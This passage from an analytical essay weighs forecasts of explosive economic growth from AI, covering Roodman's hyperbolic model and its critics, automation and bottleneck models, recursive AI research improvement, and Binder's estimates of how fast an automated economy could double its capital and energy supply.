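Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit, though Roodman had tuned the model to the same series. As a harder test, he forecast each figure after fitting the model only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Random shocks alone should produce a mix of high and low results, so these long runs suggest that growth changed in ways the equation leaves out.

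The model also fails badly for income per person. When Roodman fitted it to that series, at least half of the simulated histories went to infinity by 6600 BCE.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model omits something that would matter at very high growth rates, such as natural resources. In one simulation without random shocks, he let economic activity use up resources, and output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, because nobody in the simulation reacts to the shortage. He concludes that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable, and could implode as well as explode.

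He also thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries needs more explaining than the long acceleration before it, which is the opposite of how economists see the puzzle. In standard growth models, growth is normally steady only when the modeller assumes that some input, such as technology, grows at a steady rate. If every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away.

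### Why Davidson discounts the date

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, at first found this persuasive but later changed his mind. He came to think that a growing number of researchers, offset by discoveries becoming harder to make, explains steady growth well enough. In practice, Roodman's model relies on higher output leading to a larger population, a link that the demographic transition had already broken.

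Davidson's other objection is that the model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using the economy's recent growth rate. Because world output in 2020 was far larger than at any time before the late twentieth century, the model's median forecast for that year was 7% growth, even with data up to 2019. World growth had been nearer 3%, and growth in the richest countries nearer 2%.

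Davidson adjusted the model to start from slower growth and recorded the median year in which growth would reach 30%. The hyperbolic formula without randomness gives similar dates. With B at 0.55, the time to go from one growth rate to another is (1/old rate − 1/new rate) / 0.55.

| Growth in 2020 | Davidson's median year for 30% growth | Year from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's model) | 2043 | 2040 |
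| 3.5% | about 2075 | 2066 |
| 2% | 2110 or later | 2105 |

Much of the urgency in Roodman's forecast therefore comes from growth that hasn't happened. Growth since about 1960 may have been unusually slow and could recover, so Davidson doesn't claim that the adjusted versions are better. But he sees a deeper problem with using any of these dates to predict AI. The model estimates how quickly growth rises while the loop from output to people to ideas is running. If the loop has stopped, and only AI could restart it, the model can't predict when that will happen.

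### The case for a one-time change

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does. In this "phase transition", as he calls it, some barrier fell or some new feedback began, and growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that growth rose after 1500. Garfinkel questions whether it had been rising for thousands of years before that, as Kremer's theory requires. The early population figures are mostly guesses, and even taken at face value they don't clearly show this earlier rise. When he fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700, the exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5, so he couldn't rule out plain exponential growth.

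He also finds it strange that, if population was the main cause, the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and not in China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people. Kremer allows for differences in how productive researchers are, and points out that countries can use one another's inventions. Using others' inventions can make a small country rich, but it doesn't explain why so many of the inventions came from Britain. That explanation has to come from institutions or local conditions instead of population size.

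Modern countries show how strong other barriers to growth can be. Garfinkel suggests that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, a gap that differences in population cannot explain. Before 1800 every country may have faced some barrier of this kind, perhaps dependence on plants for almost all energy. The sources of growth also seem to have changed. Garfinkel attributes China's growth between 200 and 1800 largely to new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and much less to better machines.

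Garfinkel tests Kremer's theory with a thought experiment that he admits is a little unfair. He imagines the world of 10,000 BCE with today's population, on a planet large enough to feed everyone by hunting and gathering. If discoveries get harder as technology advances, the theory implies that these foragers would soon be innovating faster than we do, which he finds very hard to believe. Even so, he considers the phase transition only about as plausible as a noisy version of hyperbolic growth.

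### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He agreed that the early data are poor but disagreed that this supports Garfinkel's position. He argued that a model with separate growth modes needs a rate for each mode and a date for each change, and that having so many adjustable parameters makes a good fit easier to get and therefore weaker evidence for the model. A model of continuous growth with random shocks needs fewer parameters, so Christiano favours it before looking at the data. He added that people take the separate modes seriously mainly because of traditional stories about revolutions, which may be no more reliable than the population figures.

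Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial economies differ in energy, transport, education, law and much else, so he would be surprised if one simple equation described both. Christiano thought a long list of causes made gradual change more likely, unless all of them changed at once. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, and that people can observe this without knowing why it happened.

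Christiano showed that the early evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the estimate of output in 1 CE. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low, and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is believable without any acceleration. He accepted that the error could easily be this large. In his view, losing this evidence returns us to whichever theory seemed more likely beforehand. He also gave little weight to apparent sudden breaks in regional radiocarbon records, because continuous growth with random shocks often produces curves that look like two separate trends joined together.

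Christiano relied most on the data after 1500, which are the best available. The growth rate kept rising for centuries, whereas a series of a few fixed rates would produce long periods of constant growth. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost. Garfinkel is right that this period can't settle the dispute, because growth would rise during it under both theories.

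They also disagreed about how to count the evidence. Christiano expects growth to speed up once every few doublings of output, so he gives most weight to periods when output doubled often. On Roodman's figures, output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. Those last two centuries contain over 40% of the doublings but less than 2% of the years. Counting this way also makes the recent slowdown harder to dismiss, since output has doubled more than twice since 1973 without growth speeding up. Christiano accepts that decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely.

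Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong value of B. In parts of the essay, Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. A forecast of infinity requires only that B be above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is about 0.5. Garfinkel agreed with the objection. It weakens his result for the period before 1700, because most of the range for B, from −0.2 to 0.5, is above zero. Those data don't settle whether growth was accelerating.

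Roodman nevertheless accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, since his own model had underestimated growth in the nineteenth century. A one-time change explains both that underestimate and why growth later stopped rising. But it requires the extra free parameters that Christiano complained about, and Roodman knew of no simple equation that produces such episodes.

### What turns on it

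If growth did accelerate smoothly for thousands of years, the period since about 1960 is the anomaly. Slate Star Codex, in a post based on conversations with Christiano, argues that the trend ended because people stopped using extra output to raise more children. Machines replaced much of the missing labour, but "tractors can't invent things". AI that could do research would restore the old feedback by letting people use money to add researchers again, so a forecaster could treat faster growth as a return to the earlier trend.

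If Garfinkel is right, there is no trend for AI to restore. AI would have to cause a new transition, and past growth would be evidence only that such transitions are possible. He still thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate doesn't cover when the jump would come or whether AI would cause it.

Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that his case for explosive growth would be only somewhat weaker without the long acceleration, because it rests mainly on growth models in which machines do both the research and the production. This is reasonable, but the case then depends on those models being right about AI, with much less support from history.

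The smooth trend is also weaker evidence for sudden change than its infinite endpoint suggests. With B at 0.55, growth would take about 55 years to rise from 3% to 30%, and output would increase 66-fold in that time. Even if growth first jumped to the 7% that Roodman's model predicted for 2020, reaching 30% would take another twenty years. A forecaster who expects AI to raise growth tenfold within a decade is therefore predicting a break from the trend, and can't use the trend as evidence for that speed.

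## Whether automated labor and research repeat the old causes of growth

A forecaster who doesn't trust the long trend can still argue that AI would restore whatever caused it. Davidson made this argument in 2021, and much of the later debate builds on his version or answers it. Economists had already developed parts of the argument. Hanson modelled an economy with machine workers in 2001, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that automating research could make growth accelerate. Davidson connected such models to ten thousand years of history. In his account, more output once led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The demographic transition ended this feedback because higher output no longer led to more people. AI systems that could do people's work would restore it, because output could again be used to add workers.

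### Why it matters whether output can buy workers

Growth models usually start from an equation like

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is the number of workers and a is about one third. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 26%, because there are too few people to run the new machines. If it doubles both, it has in effect built a second copy of its economy, and output doubles.

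Better technology comes from research, which gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an American estimate that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%, or 2^0.32. Now suppose an economy doubles its research and every physical input that its output can buy. Output is eventually multiplied by

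2^(b + 0.32)

where b is the sum of the exponents on those physical inputs. If b + 0.32 is greater than 1, output more than doubles. The economy can then pay for an even bigger expansion next time, so growth speeds up.

| What output can buy, besides research | b | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Machines and workers | 1 | 2.5 |

Before the demographic transition, growth in output could increase the number of both machines and workers, which raised output further. This feedback weakened after the transition because more output then added only machines. AI that could replace workers would restore the stronger feedback, since more output could again expand the supply of labor.

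In the old loop, output couldn't be used to add more land, a limit the table omits. Bouscasse and colleagues put land's exponent in England in 1760 at 0.54, which leaves a b of only 0.46 for workers and machines together. Adding 0.32 gives 0.78, so growth would have faded. Growth could have accelerated in such an economy only if research had much higher returns than it does now. It may have, since the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Growth in an economy of AI workers could accelerate even with today's lower returns, as long as energy or minerals didn't become the new fixed input.

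AI workers could also multiply much faster than people, because companies can add them as fast as they can get chips and electricity. In a Malthusian economy, the new people consumed nearly all of the extra output. AI workers need power and hardware but not wages, so more of the gain could go to existing people, though not necessarily to those who depend on wages.

Davidson made another argument that doesn't depend on ancient data. He took models built to explain the steady growth since 1900 and let machines replace workers very effectively, and most of the models also produced explosive growth. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the chance at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

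### Growth from more AI workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu name three possible drivers of explosive growth: the accelerating loop, a rapid increase in the number of AI workers, and a one-off surge in output as AI takes over many tasks at once.

To isolate the effect of more workers, they assume that technology stands still and the economy simply builds more machines and AI systems. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of the hardware and electricity for one AI worker is below

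$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the country saves. They guessed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which at 2023 prices came to about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough, and many Western countries have saved that much.

The result depends heavily on the guess about how many calculations the brain does. If it does ten times as many as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the country would have to save everything it produced. The price of the same chip performance was halving about every two and a half years, so falling prices could make up that tenfold difference in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots and any rise in chip prices if everyone wanted to buy AI workers at once.

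Another objection is that more workers don't automatically make people richer. If the world's population doubled, total output might double while income per person stayed the same. If AI workers doubled output instead, the same number of people would have to consume twice as much, and without new inventions they might run out of things worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, but reply that if everyone lived as well as the richest people in their own country do now, output would rise enormously without any new technology. This is a good answer for the first few doublings, but less so for growth that continues for decades.

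They consider nine objections. The ones that most limit their confidence concern regulation, inputs such as land and energy that people can't increase quickly, the pace of automation, and the value of superhuman ability. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

They accept that governments could find and restrict the huge data centres that train AI, especially after a frightening accident. But they think lasting restrictions are unlikely, because the gains would be so large and training gets cheaper every year. They cite Britain, which banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around the ban from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Britain gave up and repealed it.

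That example shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from other countries. It is much weaker evidence about rules at home, since Britain wasn't trying to stop its own factories from using the machines. A rule that a human doctor must approve every treatment would be easier to enforce and would keep one human step in a process that AI could otherwise do alone.

### How much a few human tasks can hold back

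Economists call such a step a weak link or bottleneck. Its effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, tasks are poor substitutes, and output follows

1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/H

where s is the share of tasks that AI does, X is the output of those tasks, and H is the output of the tasks that people still do. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Now let AI do its tasks for free and without limit. The term s/X disappears, leaving Y = H / (1 − s). With H still at 1, automating 50% of tasks raises output at most 2 times, and automating 90% raises it at most 10 times.

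This assumes that the people whose tasks AI took over do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, H also rises, to 1 / (1 − s), and the limit on output becomes 1 / (1 − s)². Erdil and Besiroglu use this version to estimate the one-off surge.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay idle | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay idle | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
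|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

Automating the same 90% of tasks can therefore mean a gain of 2.7 times if displaced workers stay idle, or 100 times if they move to the remaining tasks. Real economies would fall between these cases, because a redundant accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

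A tenfold rise in output is growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but only 8% a year if it takes thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that the surge could be slow. They also point out that it is an exaggeration to assume AI is free and unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do, output couldn't rise more than tenfold even if AI could do everything.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

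Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the most detailed case that weak links will slow growth down. They use an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did all the mental work that now earns a third of national income, for free and without limit, output would rise by less than a fifth. (That is with no other changes. If the displaced workers were equally useful elsewhere, the gain could be as high as 78%.)

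They base their forecast on the past. They estimate that since 1950, machines in the American private sector have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

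To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic", and halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation shrinks the machines' lead from 3.6 points to 0.1.

For the future, they let automation produce more ideas and ideas produce more automation, and they consider two paces:

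- **AI continues the past pattern.** Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth.
- **All machines improve as fast as computers have.** Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

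If the past pattern continues, growth follows almost the same path for about 75 years whether AI eventually takes over every task or people always keep 3% of them. After that, growth explodes if AI takes every task. If people keep 3%, growth instead falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

So the reply that full automation removes the limit is correct, and Jones and Tonetti agree with it. In the formula above, the human term vanishes when s reaches 100%, and then only machines and what they run on limit output. The dispute is over whether and how soon that could happen. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

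The faster projection starts from growth that hasn't happened, the same fault Davidson found in Roodman's model. It starts at 4.2% a year, but American output per person has been growing at about 2%. Starting from 2% would about double the time to infinity under Jones and Tonetti's rough formula.

The slower projection probably underestimates growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. He adds that an AI programmer is closer to a new kind of worker than to a better machine, and that the last few years of AI progress may have changed the numbers Jones and Tonetti took from past data. These are good objections, but Coey hasn't modeled them, so nobody knows how much faster growth would be.

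The history of computing is a reason not to expect too much from one excellent technology. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones says an ordinary desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI might make that decision too, which no earlier computer could do, so this history is weaker evidence about AI that can plan its own work.

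### Research by machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. This hardly matters while AI's share is tiny, but once it rivals the human total, total research effort should grow at roughly AI's pace. Progress could still be held back by weak links, the research tasks that AI speeds up least.

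A century of progress at 2% a year multiplies technology about sevenfold. If each doubling of technology makes the next 1% of progress four times as hard, as in the earlier example, fitting that century of progress into a decade would take ten times the present research effort at the start and about 500 times as much by the end. If AI research labour grew tenfold a year after matching people's, it would reach 500 times the present effort in about three years.

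In that calculation, thinking is the only input. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less acceleration in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive, than in mathematics or computer science. A laboratory with unlimited ideas for new drugs would still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. In Benjamin Jones (2025), the effect of AI in each field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

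AI may also increase the amount of research while making it less ambitious. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model companies that choose between safe improvements and risky combinations of distant ideas. AI makes the risky combinations easier, but it also helps rivals replace a successful product sooner, so the reward doesn't last as long. At high levels of automation, companies in the model can turn to safe improvements, and growth in knowledge may slow. They also cite a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. Counting AI researchers or their papers could therefore overstate how much faster technology will advance.

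### AI that improves AI

Machines could speed up research soonest in AI itself. Better AI systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems. Past technologies had similar loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Such a loop sustains itself only if its gains outpace the rising difficulty of research.

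*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for AI progress to speed up without more people or chips. Suppose AI software becomes 1% more efficient. The remaining improvements are now harder to find, but AI is also a slightly better researcher. Progress speeds up if the two effects together increase the amount of new progress by more than 1%.

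They estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly calculate that the increase has been around 9% since companies began using coding agents. This suggests the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. He argues that one can't replace the other. No number of first-year students can match a brilliant researcher, and similarly, with many copies of a limited AI, the tasks that only humans can do will still limit progress. An AI that can do every task also isn't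 enough if the available chips can run only a few copies.

For progress to keep accelerating, capability and efficiency must each more than double when total research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings of capability and 1.07 of efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above one, and its plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases.

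Cunningham's and Tadepalli's results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued. His 49% is not an estimate of the overall chance of runaway progress, because the model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress. It also holds the number of chips fixed, though companies are buying more.

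A self-sustaining loop could still be fairly slow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasizes how long each cycle of the loop takes. If every new AI system takes six months to build, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, even if each system is a hundred times better than the last. It can do so only if the building time shrinks towards zero. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

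The loop might also involve many companies rather than one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an industry in which no company improves its own systems fast enough to sustain acceleration, but the companies together can if they share their advances. Rising difficulty can later end the acceleration.

### From faster software to a faster economy

AI software has already improved far faster than any economy has grown. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or by a factor of about two and a half each year. World output continued to grow by a few percent a year over the same period.

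One reason is that software is a small part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti put it at about 2% of American output. By their formula, making everything software does free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Another reason is that AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. For example, a system that finds faster ways to train language models may not help in a hospital.

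Trammell and Korinek find that automating production matters more for growth than automating research. If machines can do all the work of making goods, including more machines, growth rises dramatically even if people still do the research. Automating research would speed up this change but may not be enough on its own to cause it.

Research in one industry can still help others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two links between industries: discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. In the paper's simulation, growth approaches infinity within six years when AI does all software research and automation in other fields reaches just 5%.

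That differs greatly from Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% in 2075, and much of the difference comes from how fast each team expects automation to proceed. Jones and Tonetti take their pace from American industries since 1950 or, in their faster case, from the computer industry. Davidson and colleagues take theirs from recent AI progress, and find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Neither pace has much support as a forecast for the whole economy, because the historical pace comes from machines that couldn't learn new jobs by themselves, and the AI pace comes mainly from software, where a program can test thousands of ideas without building anything.

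### Which causes AI shares

Set beside farming and British industrialisation, AI has a mixture of old causes and new ones.

| | Farming | Industry in Britain | AI that could do most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output brings more workers | Yes, through births | Yes, until birth rates fell | Yes, through chips and robots |
| A limit it loosens | Food from each hectare | Dependence on land for heat and motion | Number of human workers and researchers |
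| New source of energy | Feed for draft animals | Coal | None of its own |
| Where it starts | Food, most of the economy | A few industries | Office work and research |
| What slows its spread | Families clearing land and moving | Building engines, mills and railways | Chips, power, robots, rules and retraining |

AI most resembles the old causes of growth in that output supports more workers, who produce more output. AI could run this loop much faster than families did, which supports the claim that a step change is possible. But farmers' children could do every job their parents did, and AI can't do the same without robots that are good and cheap enough to repair pipes and build power stations. Until then, the need for human workers will still limit growth, and AI will repeat the old loop only in part.

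AI also resembles steam engines because it replaces human effort with something people can manufacture. But because AI is software, it could spread to many more jobs at once than steam engines did.

The largest difference is energy. Farming and coal both gave people much more of it. AI may help engineers design better solar panels or reactors, but it isn't an energy source itself, and every AI worker a company adds increases electricity use.

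## How fast an automated economy could double its energy supply

An economy run by AI would need much more electricity, but its robots could also build the power stations. Its energy supply could grow as fast as mines, factories and power stations could produce more of themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates that speed in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts by assuming that robots and computers do all the work and that production otherwise stays as it is today.

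### How fast capital could copy itself

Binder relies on input-output tables, which the US government compiles by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Combining the tables with data on each industry's buildings and equipment gives the maximum reinvestment growth rate, which is the fastest an economy could grow if all its output went into copying its own capital.

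Imagine an economy with two industries:

- **Machines:** producing $1 of machines a year takes $1 of machines already in place, and uses up $0.20 of energy.
- **Energy:** producing $1 of energy a year takes $4 of machines, in the form of power stations.

If the first industry makes M of machines a year, the second has to supply 0.2M of energy. Together they own M + 4 × 0.2M, or 1.8M, of machines. All the new machines go into expansion, so the economy's growth rate is

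g = M / 1.8M = 0.56 a year

With continuous compounding at a growth rate g of 0.56 per year, the energy supply doubles every ln 2 / 0.56 years, or about every 1.25 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, g would fall to 0.46.

Energy is only a sixth of this economy's output, but power stations are 44% of its capital. If they needed twice as much capital, the economy would take 1.8 years to double. The example economy needs no human workers, so a labor shortage can't slow its growth.

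Binder solves the same problem for 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. This table gives his results in years per doubling, with each row adding a complication to the one above:

| Assumption added | Equipment used as much as now | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
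| Mines and fuel supply need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume nearly half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These figures include a May 2026 revision, in which Binder made his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and found moderately slower growth. His headline estimate of roughly one doubling a year assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If people also shared in the gains, a doubling time of two to three years would be more realistic.

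Even doubling in three years is much faster than the earlier equation for capital growth implies. The main reason is that a self-copying economy would build few of the houses, shops and offices that make up much of today's capital. A dollar invested in a machine factory adds far more to yearly output than a dollar invested in a house.

Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000. If it worked almost every hour of the year, it would replace about $260,000 of labor at $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. Most humanoid robots today cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though they are built in small numbers. For computing, he uses the same rough guess about the human brain as Erdil and Besiroglu.

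In his later article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. His earlier results don't really support that, because in them such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when factories run day and night.

### Starting from today's economy

To grow this fast, the American economy would have to shift its output toward machinery and construction. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. In the second part of the series, Binder models this shift using 71 broader industries. In the model, a planner decides what each industry should build, on the condition that nobody's consumption falls.

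Machinery and metals double within months. Energy is the slowest of the essential industries to double, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder measures energy by the output of utilities, which leaves out most of the oil that vehicles burn.

| Years after full automation until energy output is | Equipment used as much as now | Factories running day and night |
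|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times as large | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times as large | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These results assume that a new power station works as soon as somebody pays for it, and that people never consume more than they do now. With more realistic construction times and saving, Binder expects the first doubling to take four to five years, even with factories running day and night. That is growth of 15% to 19% a year, about twice as fast as China's energy use grew in the 2000s.

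His central case still requires people to save half of what they produce, whereas Americans consume about four-fifths. It also uses an average building lag of six months, which corresponds to about a year of construction because materials go into a building gradually. If construction takes two years, the first doubling takes 5.8 years with half of output saved, and 6.7 years with 30% saved.

A planner who foresees everything will also do better than investors who have to guess, so real growth with the same methods would probably be slower. But some of the shift towards machinery might happen before automation is complete.

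A simpler calculation suggests that how soon output doubles depends only weakly on how much people invest. Suppose outside investors fund a separate robot economy, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. The gap is this small because most of the growth comes from the robot economy's own reinvestment.

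### Other methods and cheaper power

Keeping today's methods is a cautious assumption, because people chose them when labor was expensive. In the third part, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also allows older methods that wouldn't make sense at high wages, such as a steel mill with many workers and few machines, because they become practical when robots are cheap and machines are scarce. His central estimate is that the economy could then double every four to eight months. The gains from removing offices are fairly safe. The other gains depend on how far engineers could simplify equipment, and on comparisons between industries that have changed greatly since 1947.

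The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks at energy itself. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If it takes P years, an energy supply built from it can't grow faster than

g = 1 / P

even if everything else is free. For utility-scale solar power in the American tables, P is about 1.6 years, so the energy supply needs at least 1.1 years to double. Running the economy on solar power instead of today's energy sources raises the doubling time for the whole economy from about seven months to seventeen, under the assumptions of this part.

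Binder then sketches a solar power system that engineers might build after decades of progress. Its panels are thin plastic films that roll out across the ground and last one year instead of twenty-five. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that make the system and delays in its supply chain, energy supply could double in between ten days and a month.

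That limit applies only to energy, and Binder admits that robots and chips may be harder to make quickly. The design also needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that he assumes will last a year but that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. His analysis is decent evidence that physics allows much faster growth than today's solar industry could achieve, but weak evidence about the first decade after automation.

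### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, get a similar answer from less data. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and they think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. They also estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost and, after several adjustments, again get about a year. In practice, they expect the first doublings to take a few years.

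The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

They think AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots are ready by directing human workers, partly by making ordinary firms as well run as the best. Binder is more cautious about this and assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and average factories.

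They also expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. In the American economy as a whole, costs have halved for roughly every three doublings of production. If robots follow that pattern, the first three doublings might take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. All the doublings would then fit into six years. This is hyperbolic growth, with B equal to one third. As before, the weakness is that it assumes a pattern from modern industry continues while robot numbers rise a billionfold, until robots double in hours. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one slowly improving type of equipment could slow the rest.

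Actual robot production is a useful check on the first few years. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number was doubling every six months, though most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was 570,000 and took eight years to double.

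Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden surges in demand. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry took four years even with government money and wartime urgency. If demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for robot joints, which is currently enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

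These forecasts assume that people still run the factories, so they don't show how fast robots could build robots. But they suggest that building the first large robot workforce would take several years, which Binder's timetable leaves out because it starts when automation is complete.

### Chips, fuel, demand and permits

A commenter on the series argued that advanced chip factories could be the bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small share of the capital, and that the economy could make up for long waits by building more chip factories in advance. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a problem could be hidden inside one of his broader industries. This gap is important because an input can be a small part of total cost and still be essential, as energy was in Sweden, and the tables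 don't show whether a chip industry could grow tenfold in a few years at any price.

Fuel is a clearer problem. About half of all recoverable oil has been used, leaving roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that making the economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, or with solar panels and four hours of storage, lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5, not counting construction delays and consumption. A reliable solar grid would need more than four hours of storage, so switching to solar would lengthen the doubling time further.

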